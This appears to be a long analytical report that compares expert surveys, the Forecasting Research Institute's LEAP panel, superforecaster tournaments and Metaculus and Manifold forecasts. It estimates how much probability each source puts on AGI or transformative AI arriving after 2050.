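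Both groups therefore expected a system to pass these tests before Bostrom recognised AGI. If we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 answers to the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' probability reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their median for advanced AI. For the experts, the gap is about a decade. These gaps make sense if the four tests are an easier target. The tests are a poor stand-in for transformative AI because a system could pass all of them and change very little.

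The institute also asked when an AI system would have written at least three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help. The median answer was 2038 among AI experts and 2050 among superforecasters, so the superforecasters gave about even odds that it would happen after 2050.

### The survey afterwards

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey that, unlike the tournament, had no rewards for accuracy and no discussion. The survey drew more answers than the tournament's questions on AI timing, with responses from 78 superforecasters and up to 59 experts, 23 of them AI specialists.

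The tournament counted AGI as having arrived once cheap AI could replace people in all kinds of work, or once AI had changed the world as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, all experts 25% and AI experts 20%. For transformative AI by 2070, defined by a year in which world output grows more than 15%, superforecasters gave 3.8%, all experts 16% and AI experts 15%. World output has never grown that fast, even during the Industrial Revolution, so this definition is much stricter than Karnofsky's.

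Neither question included 2050, but the chance of arrival by 2050 can't be higher than the chance by 2070, so the 2070 forecasts set a lower limit on the probability after 2050.

| Probability after 2050 | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" (tournament) | About 68% | 41–46% | 41–47% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI (tournament) | 79.5% | 54.5% | 54% |
| AGI (survey) | At least 87% | At least 75% | At least 80% |
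| Growth above 15% (survey) | At least 96% | At least 84% | At least 85% |

Someone could believe that AGI will probably arrive this century and that annual growth will never reach 15%. Karger suggests that the superforecasters expected society to absorb new capabilities gradually and under regulation, without a sudden jump in output. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that growth was one of the subjects on which the groups disagreed most, with AI experts giving a 25% chance of a year with 15% growth before 2100 and superforecasters 2–3%. But the 25% came from only five AI experts. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 3%.

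### Answers that contradict each other

The survey answers about growth above 15% are inconsistent. Respondents gave one probability for transformative AI by 2070, defined as growth above 15%, and another for growth above 15% by 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070, but it was lower in all three groups.

| Growth above 15% in some year | By 2070 | By 2100 |
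|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Some superforecasters must have contradicted themselves if the same 78 people answered both questions, as the matching totals suggest. The contradiction can't have come only from taking medians, as sometimes happens, because if every superforecaster had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. Perhaps people thought of dramatic scenarios when they read the words "transformative AI" and of ordinary growth statistics when they read the plain question.

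The answers about AGI have a similar problem. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two-year difference in deadlines can hardly explain these gaps.

The gap between the survey and the tournament is larger still. A straight line through the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom gives a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, over three times the 13% in the survey. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI would have to do more to replace all human labour than to convince Bostrom it is AGI. Asking about "every job" instead of "every task" changed AI Impacts' figures by a similar amount. Most of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had also never answered the Bostrom question, and they may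 have been more sceptical than those who had. The published figures don't show how much of the gap each of these differences explains.

In a later project by the institute, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, nevertheless gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The worried participants gave 88%. Anyone who accepted both the sceptics' 90% by 2100 and the survey's 13% by 2070 would have to put a 77% chance on it happening between those years.

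The superforecasters' 79.5% is the best single figure the tournament offers, because it applies directly to 2050 and comes from people who had discussed the question and had some reward for care. It is also close to what the biological anchors model gives when some of the superforecasters' other forecasts are used as inputs. But a change of wording can move the figure down to about two-thirds or up past 90%, so it would be a mistake to quote 79.5% as "what superforecasters think" and treat the decimal place as meaningful. The AI experts' figure is even less dependable, since it goes from 54% with five people to at least 80% with 23 people and a stricter definition. The order of the groups is more stable than any of the numbers, with superforecasters putting more probability after 2050 than experts did on every question in the table.

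### Why participants expected a long wait

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar collects them. The most common argument for late arrival was that making existing systems bigger wouldn't be enough. Several teams thought AGI would need at least one new breakthrough, and nobody can predict when that will come. One team pointed out that earlier approaches to AI had also improved quickly before reaching their limits. You can't tell from the trend alone whether growth will continue or is about to level off.

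Other participants replied that scaling might well be enough, and that their own teams could be badly underestimating it. According to one summary, not every obstacle has to be overcome for AGI to arrive this century. That is a good point about 2100, but a weaker one about 2050, because there is less time to find ways around the obstacles by then.

Many forecasters also doubted that skill at separate tasks would add up to general ability. The advanced-AI question required four abilities in one system, which some thought much harder than passing each test separately. The recorded counterargument was that Gato, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had already handled a wide variety of tasks. Systems that converse, program and answer questions in many fields have since become everyday products, so this reason for expecting a long wait is now much weaker. The narrower worry that researchers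 may not bother to train such a system on *Montezuma's Revenge* remains more plausible, but that could delay a "yes" on the question without delaying any important progress in AI.

Some teams expected the last part of the problem to take the longest, citing driverless cars, where about the first 90% had taken 10% of the work. Others expected a shortage of training data, because most human behaviour has never been digitised, or a shortage of money. One team calculated that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach $200 billion by about 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. These are better reasons to doubt AGI by 2030 than AGI by 2050. A limit on spending, for example, would have to hold back progress for decades to account for most of an 80% chance of arrival after 2050.

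Participants also considered events outside AI research, including recessions, laws against AI development, sabotage of AI systems and catastrophes unrelated to AI. One team noted that some forecasters put the chance of human extinction over long periods above 5%. Those forecasters couldn't name a year by which advanced AI was 95% likely, so they answered "never". War could delay AI by halting research or speed it up by setting off an arms race. One team cited an argument it attributed to Bostrom, that we may be living in a simulation whose operators would prevent us from building AGI.

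Finally, sceptics pointed out that people have been forecasting human-level AI for about 75 years, usually too optimistically. Several teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example, and some thought the Metaculus community was also too optimistic about technology. Their opponents answered that AI had recently been passing milestones sooner than experts expected, and that Metaculus had a good record overall.

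One team traced much of its disagreement to this choice of evidence. Members who extended the trend of the previous few years expected advanced AI within about a decade, while members who looked at the whole history of the field expected it much later. Both methods are reasonable, and in October 2022 it was hard to say which was better suited to AI. The recent trend has since continued for another four years, so it is harder to dismiss as a short burst now than it was when the superforecasters made their forecasts.

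## How much do expert panels polled in 2026 put after 2050?

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new, larger group of experts when AGI would arrive. Their median year was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, their answers put about 60% of the probability after 2050. The superforecasters' answers put about 56% there, far less than the 79.5% that Hadshar reports for the superforecasters of 2022.

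### Who is on the panel

The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025 and plans to survey every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts after three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

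The institute wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult, so it listed highly cited researchers, people who had written top-rated conference papers, staff at leading AI companies and researchers at think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 had completed at least one survey by late 2025. Others joined on a colleague's recommendation.

So few people took part that the panel could easily be unrepresentative. About 28% of members had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of the people invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the results of the first three surveys barely changed. As with AI Impacts' checks, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between members and otherwise similar people who didn't take part.

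The panel's mix of experts probably doesn't distort its forecasts much. In the first three surveys, the institute compared every pair of expert types on each question, and economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than people who build AI. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reports statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce.

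Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. They therefore gave the questions more thought than AI Impacts' respondents did, but far less than the tournament's participants did. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, though the prizes encourage care mainly on the short-range questions.

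### The calculation

The institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It used its strict definition of AGI, which requires a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the human cost.

The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help. A system could qualify without being able to fix a pipe, but it would be disqualified if there were even one desk job in which AI could do only 85% of the tasks.

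Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% among experts, with conditional quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. The chance by the end of 2050 is therefore roughly:

F(2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

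That leaves 60% after 2050. A third of this, 20 percentage points, is the chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100, if ever.

The condition also moves the median later. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the experts' unconditional median for AGI at about 2057, roughly seven years after the year in the institute's headline.

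Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, but their median year, assuming arrival by then, was 2047. This implies a 40% chance by 2047, half of the 80%, and so at most 60% after 2050. If their cumulative probability rises after the median as steeply as the experts' does, it reaches 44% by 2050, which leaves 56%. Their unconditional median would then be 2054 or 2055.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
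|---|---|---|
| Panel agrees before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| By end of 2050 | 40% | About 44% |
| 2051–2099 | 40% | About 36% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | 20% |
| **After 2050** | **60%** | **About 56%** |

These figures multiply one median by another, which doesn't always give the median of the panelists' own products. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. If they put the chance that it arrives by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, at 80%, 50% and 20% respectively, the products are 76%, 40% and 8%. The median is 40%, the same as multiplying the medians. But if the first panelist's conditional chance is 20% and the third's is 80%, the products are 19%, 40% and 32%, and the median drops to 32%. The shortcut works well when the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems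 likely here, though the institute's summary doesn't show whether it's true.

The institute calculated the quartiles, 2039 and 2065, by taking the medians of the experts' own lower and upper quartiles, so they show how uncertain a typical expert is but not how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in the first three surveys. On the question of what share of American work hours would involve generative AI in 2030, the median quartiles were 9% and 28%. Pooling all the experts' distributions widened the range to between 7% and 35%.

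A pooled curve for AGI would probably be wider too, with an upper quartile later than 2065 and an unconditional median later than 2057. The probability after 2050 should change less, because 2050 is in the middle of the conditional curve. But a few experts who gave AGI very little chance this century could lower the average chance below 80%, which would raise the probability after 2050 above 60%.

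The experts' 60% falls between the two figures from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% for every task and 81% for every job. It is a little surprising that the experts' figure isn't below 47%, since they had seen two and a half more years of progress and didn't have to consider physical work. One reason may be that AI Impacts told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, while the published LEAP question doesn't include that condition. Another may be that panelists were predicting when their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it actually did.

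The panel has completed later surveys, but the institute's published highlights from the ninth and tenth, which ran from May to July 2026, contain no new AGI date.

### When will the panel agree?

The question asks about the panel's opinion, which lets the institute settle it without ruling on the definition itself. The 40% is therefore the chance that most panelists will have recognised AGI by the end of 2050. They might recognise it late, because someone would have to show that a system can beat strong professionals in every desk job, and panelists might reasonably want to see it at work in law firms and hospitals first. They might also agree too early, especially if they test a system mainly on the kind of work they do themselves.

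The experts' curve rises by about 1.3 percentage points a year just after 2050. If the panel takes three years to recognise AGI, the chance that AGI exists by 2050 equals the chance that the panel agrees by 2053, which is 44%. That would lower the probability of AGI arriving after 2050 from 60% to 56%. If the panel agrees three years too soon, that probability would rise to about 65%. A delay of a few years therefore matters less than the condition about 2100. It is hard to be more precise because nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050, or whether it will still exist.

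The requirement that AGI be commercially available could cause another delay. A company might build a system that passes every other part of the test and keep it for its own use, or a government might stop its release. In the panel's next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might last only a few months, but a forecast of when AGI will first exist should still be somewhat earlier than the panel's forecast of when customers can buy it.

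A footnote to the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile but drops the requirement to cover every occupation. The longer definition is a better guide to what the 60% means because it appears beside the results and is much more exact.

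### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute had run into trouble before with a question about its panelists' future opinions. Its first survey, in 2025, described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

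A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* raised two objections. The first was that panelists would be choosing the best match out of three, so "rapid" could win even if the world didn't fit the description very well. The second, more serious objection was that panelists had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win.

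To see how far apart the two numbers can be, take an invented panelist who gives rapid progress a 25% chance. This panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is then:

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The institute's scoring rule for such estimates penalises the square of the error, so the panelist's best answer is 30%, even though the chance of rapid progress is 25%. Another panelist who expected the panel to split evenly whatever happened would answer 50%, however likely they thought rapid progress was.

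The institute accepted both criticisms and corrected its text. The launch post now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The correction doesn't fix the underlying data. The institute's own researchers had treated the answers as probabilities, so some respondents probably did too, and nobody can tell how many.

The 2026 AGI question is better because panelists gave the probability of a definite event, that more than half of them will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability and can be multiplied by another one. But the Forecasting Research Institute's heading above the result leaves out the panel's agreement and makes it easy to miss that the 2050 date is conditional.

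### As big as the Industrial Revolution

AGI is only a proxy for transformative AI, but the eighth survey also asked a more direct question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", for which the institute's examples have included agriculture, the printing press and the Industrial Revolution. Level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans.

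On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). The superforecasters gave 31.5%. The experts had given 32% in summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters raised their expected level by about twice as much as the experts did.

Any effect that large by 2040 would also count by 2050, so at most 65% of the experts' probability can lie after 2050, and at most 68.5% of the superforecasters'. The true figures should be lower, because these limits leave out the chance that AI first has such an effect in the 2040s. The experts' chance of AGI rises by about 18 points during that decade. If their chance of a level-9 effect rose by the same amount, 47% would be left after 2050. That figure is a guess, because the institute didn't ask about such an effect in the 2040s. Level 9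 is also a slightly low bar for transformative AI, since AI could match the printing press without matching the Industrial Revolution.

The same experts put only about 22% on AGI by 2040. They seem to think, as Karnofsky did when he defined transformative AI, that AI could change the world on this scale before it can do every desk job. The comparison is loose because the 35% is a mean, which a minority of very high forecasts can raise, while the 22% comes from medians.

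### Rapid progress, modest growth

Forecasts look very different when economic growth is the test. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The sample sizes and dates are from the Forecasting Research Institute (2026).

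In every group, the median respondent expected annual growth of about 2.5%. This is higher than the 1.7% that governments and private forecasters typically forecast for the long run, but far below the 15% growth in world output that some sources use to define transformative AI. An economy doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and in five years at 15%.

The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI by then surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Even assuming this scenario, experts expected economic growth of only about 4% a year by 2050, and economists expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half of the drop.

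The economists said they expected so little growth because new technologies have historically taken a long time to spread, the population is ageing, and shortages of infrastructure could hold AI back. Slow adoption is a weaker reason for expecting little growth in 2050, because in the rapid scenario businesses would have had twenty years to adopt the technology. Respondents were much less certain about growth in this scenario than about growth in general. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, not of how soon such AI would arrive.

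A later LEAP survey gives a better idea than the 4% median of how much probability these experts would put on growth of 15%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For emerging and developing economies, the median was close to 6%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%.

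World growth is a weighted average of growth in these two groups, so it can't exceed 15% unless growth in at least one of them does. The chance that either group does so in 2050 is probably well below 10% even with rapid AI progress, and should be lower still with slow progress. World growth could pass 15% in an earlier year and then fall back, but these forecasts give little sign that the experts expect this. The experts therefore probably put more than 90% of their probability for transformative AI, defined this way, after 2050, in line with the follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament.

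Some economists think explosive growth is much more likely. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds that growth will far exceed recent rates by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. Applying those odds to the panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 gives about a 20% chance of such growth by 2050. That estimate is on the high side because it assumes no delay between AGI and the growth it causes, and it still leaves 80% after 2050.

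## How much do Metaculus and other forecasting platforms put after 2050?

Metaculus, where anyone with an account can forecast, has open questions on AGI, transformative AI and explosive economic growth. Its latest forecasts put roughly 10% of the probability after 2050 for a "first general AI system", 33–40% for transformative AI, and about 60% for a year in which world output grows by 30%. The prediction market Manifold and small teams of forecasters provide a few more figures, most of them harder to interpret.

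### How a date question works

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster makes a probability curve over a range of years by combining up to five bell-shaped curves (logistic distributions) and choosing the weight of each. If the upper end of the range is open, they can also put probability beyond it. The site combines everyone's forecasts into a "community prediction", based on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and displays its quartiles. A forecast counts until the forecaster changes or withdraws it.

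Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site records only the total probability beyond a question's upper limit, not how it is spread over later years. To prevent extreme scores, the site also adds about one percentage point of probability to every forecast, spread evenly over the question's whole range. The forecast of someone who is certain of 2030 therefore still includes a little probability after 2050.

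Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, counting zero for any time left after the answer is known. In early 2025, its general-AI question was due to close in December 2199. If general AI arrives in 2030, a forecaster who was right from the start will earn about a twentieth of what the same forecast would earn on a question that ran its full term, so people who forecast on it are presumably doing so mostly out of interest.

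### The first general AI system

The general-AI question has about 1,900 forecasters, far more than any other question here. According to the criteria in Metaculus' question, which Manifold has copied for a market of its own, a single system must be able to:

- get through a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which judges try to expose it as a machine;
- control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions;
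- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming collection on the first attempt.

In the March 2026 copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the exam criterion requires a 90% average across the questions, with no minimum for each subject. Nobody has to run all four tests, because a credible statement from the developer is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author picks.

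In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters had a median of November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The upper quartile is 14 years before 2050, so the share after 2050 is probably well under 25%. The median was about four years from the date of the reading and the upper quartile about ten. A lognormal curve through those two points leaves about 9% after 2050.

Extending a curve so far past its last known point is risky, but two published figures provide a check on the method. For the transformative AI question in July 2025, the same calculation gives 11.7% after 2100, and the published figure was 11.1%. For the general-AI question in February 2025, it gives 0.6% after 2199, and the published figure was 1.7%. The forecasts may therefore put somewhat more probability on very late dates than the curve does, but "about a tenth" is probably right to within a few points.

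| Date of reading | Median | Quartiles | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 2055 | | Over 50% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | About 12% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | About 20% |
| Mid-2026 | February 2033 | March 2029, June 2041 | About 14% |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | About 9% |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | | Probably under 10% |

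The median shifted earlier by 25 years between early 2022 and February 2025, when it was April 2030. By October 2025, when a neighbouring question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) displayed the forecast alongside its own, the median had shifted three years later, to 2033, and the share after 2050 had risen from about 12% to about 20%. The median was still in 2033 in mid-2026, but the upper quartile had shifted four years earlier. The latest median is again April 2030, which is now less than three and a half years away, compared with just over five in February 2025. The tournament superforecasters of 2022, who considered a very similar list of tests with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car, put about 68% after 2050.

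These forecasts may be weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. *Forecasting AGI* (2025), a comparison of Metaculus and Manifold questions, calls the question only a rough proxy even for AGI. Robotics was lagging behind the other abilities, so a system could do every purely intellectual task a person can do and still fail because it couldn't build the car. A system could also meet all the criteria without being able to work independently for long enough to replace people in office jobs. Exams and programming are no longer much of an obstacle, so the forecast now depends largely on robotics and on when someone chooses to arrange the conversation with judges, neither of which has much to do with an industrial revolution.

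### Transformative AI by name

Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) is closer to the subject. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, says it covers AI that achieves in years the scientific and technological progress that would otherwise take decades. This is a paraphrase, so the resolution criteria may be stricter or looser.

In July 2025, 155 forecasters had a median of June 2037, with quartiles of August 2029 and May 2059, and put 11.1% after 2100. Here 2050 falls between the median and the upper quartile, which are almost 22 years apart, and the end of 2050 comes 13.5 years after the median:

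F(2050) ≈ 50% + 25% × 13.5/21.9 ≈ 65%

That leaves a 35% probability of arrival after 2050 or never, or 31% with a lognormal curve. About a third of that probability is on arrival after 2100 or never, and the rest is on the second half of the century.

The forecast shifted to later dates that autumn. By the end of October 2025, the median was May 2042 and the upper quartile was January 2069, which implies a 38–42% probability after 2050. By 26 February 2026, the median had moved earlier, to May 2040. If the spread of the forecast hadn't changed much, the probability after 2050 was then 35–40%.

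This is three or four times the share for the first general AI system. Some of the gap may come from who answered, since the two groups of forecasters differ in size (169 and about 1,800 in early 2026) and probably in outlook. But it makes sense for this share to be higher, because an AI system passing four tests changes little by itself.

### Explosive growth

Other Metaculus questions use economic statistics to judge whether transformative AI has arrived. In the background to one, the Metaculus user nostramus explains the reasoning, quoting a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The Industrial Revolution sped up world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year to 1%. Growth is now 2–3% a year, so a similar acceleration would bring it to 20–30%, and world output would double within four years. The Metaculus questions count only growth that actually happens, whereas Cotra's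 definition concerns what AI could do if people used it wherever it was profitable.

One Metaculus question is in which year inflation-adjusted world output will first be 30% above its previous peak. In July 2025 the median forecast was October 2050, which puts about half the probability after 2050. By October 2025 the median was January 2055, with quartiles of December 2035 and 2123, as shown on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). That puts about 55% of the probability after 2050. By late February 2026 the median was October 2059, with quartiles of August 2038 and 2134, which puts about 60% after 2050.

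The number of forecasters was 114 in both October and February. Nobody new had joined, so the median's shift of almost five years must have come from some forecasters changing or withdrawing their forecasts, or from the site giving old forecasts less weight.

WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked about growth before 2050, so the forecasts need no interpolation. In late October 2025, 92 forecasters gave a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year period before 2050, leaving 57% for later or never. The whole four-year period must fall before 2050, so an economic take-off that started in 2048 would not count. In December 2024, the Metaculus figure was 34.4%, from 91 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 5% to 50%.

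Forecasts for a much lower threshold are similar. In June 2025, Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052 and a lower quartile of December 2037, which leaves about 53% after 2050. The 36 forecasters put 20.2% after 2170. They seem to expect either explosive growth or more or less ordinary growth, since about two years of 30% growth would be enough to bring the ten-year average to 6%.

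| Metaculus question | Reading | Forecasters | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | Second half of 2026 | 1,900 | About 9% |
| Transformative AI | October 2025 | 163 | 38–42% |
| Ten-year average growth above 6% | June 2025 | 36 | About 53% |
| World output doubles in four years | October 2025 | 92 | 57% (from the start of 2050) |
| World output 30% above any earlier year | February 2026 | 114 | About 60% |

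Metaculus forecasters are also unsure that AGI would bring explosive growth. In October 2025, 174 of them gave a 58% chance that output will grow by at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. So even if human-level AI were certain to arrive by 2035, there could be up to a 42% chance that such growth would first come after 2050.

Another Metaculus question suggests an earlier date. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 69 forecasters gave a median of 3.35 years between AGI and the first year in which output is 25% higher than in any previous year. In early 2026 the median was about four years, and the general-AI median was September 2032. Adding these together suggests growth of 25% in about 2036, while the forecast for growth of 30% was 2059. Medians don't strictly add, and 30% is a slightly higher bar than 25%, but neither seems enough to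 explain a gap of 23 years. More likely, different people answered each question and nobody had to make the answers agree.

The sharpest disagreement is over 30% growth by the start of 2043, the subject of a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan. In December 2024, 37 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave an 84.4% chance that it wouldn't happen, or about 16% that it would. The October 2025 curve for the question about the first year of 30% growth implies about 35%. In mid-2025, 30 traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* gave 45%. These forecasts were made within a year of each other and concern nearly the same event, yet they differ by tens of percentage points. The difference between 53% and 60% after 2050 is therefore too small to give much weight.

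### Manifold

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, buy and sell shares in possible answers instead of drawing curves, and the share prices serve as probabilities. They trade in a virtual currency called mana, which, according to AI Impacts, people can buy and give to charity but can't turn back into cash.

Most of Manifold's AGI markets can't be used to estimate the probability of arrival after 2050. The largest, *AGI When?*, has about 1,100 traders and is about a demanding version of the Turing test. Its last year is 2049, which the traders understand as "2049 or later". The headline year is a mean, not a median, as one trader found after noticing that the page showed 2031 although the years up to 2029 already added up to 62%. A later copy of the page shows 2046. On a scale that ends in 2049, a mean that late would require roughly three-quarters of the probability to lie after 2037.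 Either the traders have completely changed their minds or the number is wrong, so it is safer to ignore it.

Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general-AI question runs to 2100, so it allows for late dates. In April 2026 it had only 23 traders and a mean of 2036. That mean doesn't give the probability of arrival after 2050, but it limits it to about 41%, because putting 41% on 2051 and the rest on spring 2026 would already produce a mean of 2036. The true probability must be much lower, since nobody thinks AGI will arrive either immediately or in 25 years, with no chance of it arriving in between.

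Questions that set a higher bar get later forecasts. In Manifold's *In which year will a majority of AI researchers concur*, 146 traders bet on when most AI researchers will agree that a fairly general superintelligent AI exists. They put 32% on "some year after 2040" and 4% on never, for a total of 36%. The listed answers add up to 87%, and scaling them to 100% raises that total to about 41%. This is an upper limit on the probability after 2050, because it also includes the 2040s.

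In Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%*, 14 traders gave a 22% chance that world output will multiply about a hundredfold in a single year before 2050, which leaves 78% for later or never. That 22% is higher than the probability of a 30% increase by 2043 in the Caplan question, which is hard to believe even with seven extra years.

These problems limit what the platforms can show about the probability of late arrival. Narrow criteria can make a forecast early because a system could pass the test without changing the world, or late because the test requires something nobody builds, such as a robot that assembles a toy car. The range of years can also hide the late probability. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* stops at 2035, so it contains nothing about 2050. Thin participation lets a handful of people set the figure, as in Manifold's *What will be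 the first year that a poll majority says*, where six traders put 14% on "Other". More traders wouldn't entirely solve this, because a bet on 2060 ties up money for decades. A trader who thinks the late years are underpriced has little reason to correct the price when the same mana could earn a return on next month's election. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls this a classic problem with long-range markets and suggests loans to traders as a possible remedy.

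### Small teams of forecasters

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. In January 2023, eight of its members estimated when AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of people and can consult experts. Samotsvety (2023) asked them to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its letter. On average, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. That leaves 37% for after 2050 or never, with 18% between 2050 and 2100 and 19% after 2100 or never.

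| Share after 2050 | 2051–2100 | After 2100 or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest forecaster | 3% | 22% | 25% |
| Average of all eight | 18% | 19% | 37% |
| Latest forecaster | 23% | 33% | 56% |

The earliest forecaster put 75% on AGI by 2050 but added only three points for the next fifty years. A footnote explains that this person put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80–90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. For someone with this view, the probability left after 2050 is mostly the chance of such a catastrophe and has little to do with slow progress in AI.

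A few months earlier, Samotsvety's members had given a 32% chance within 20 years and 73% by 2100. A straight line between those two points leaves about 62% after 2050, so the share fell by about 25 points over one winter. Samotsvety gives several reasons, including more time to work through the arguments, experience of using the latest systems, and a shift from statistical base rates towards imagining progress year by year. It also warns that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part, but nearly the same people took part both times, so a change in membership can't explain much of the fall.

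In spring 2026, five forecasters at Sentinel, a team that watches for signs of global catastrophe, gave median years of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Four of them therefore put less than half the probability after 2050, and the fifth put about half there. At least one answered "never" when asked for the year by which superintelligence was 90% likely.

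These forecasts assume that no catastrophe occurs and that neither governments nor companies slow AI down, so the unconditional probability of arrival after 2050 should be higher. But superintelligence is much harder to achieve than AGI, so the same five people would presumably give a lower probability of a post-2050 arrival for a system that only matched a good professional.

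## How much probability does the biological anchors model put after 2050?

Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. The model calculates its probabilities from the amount of computation that training a transformative AI might take and the year when someone could first afford it, whereas survey respondents and tournament participants give theirs directly.

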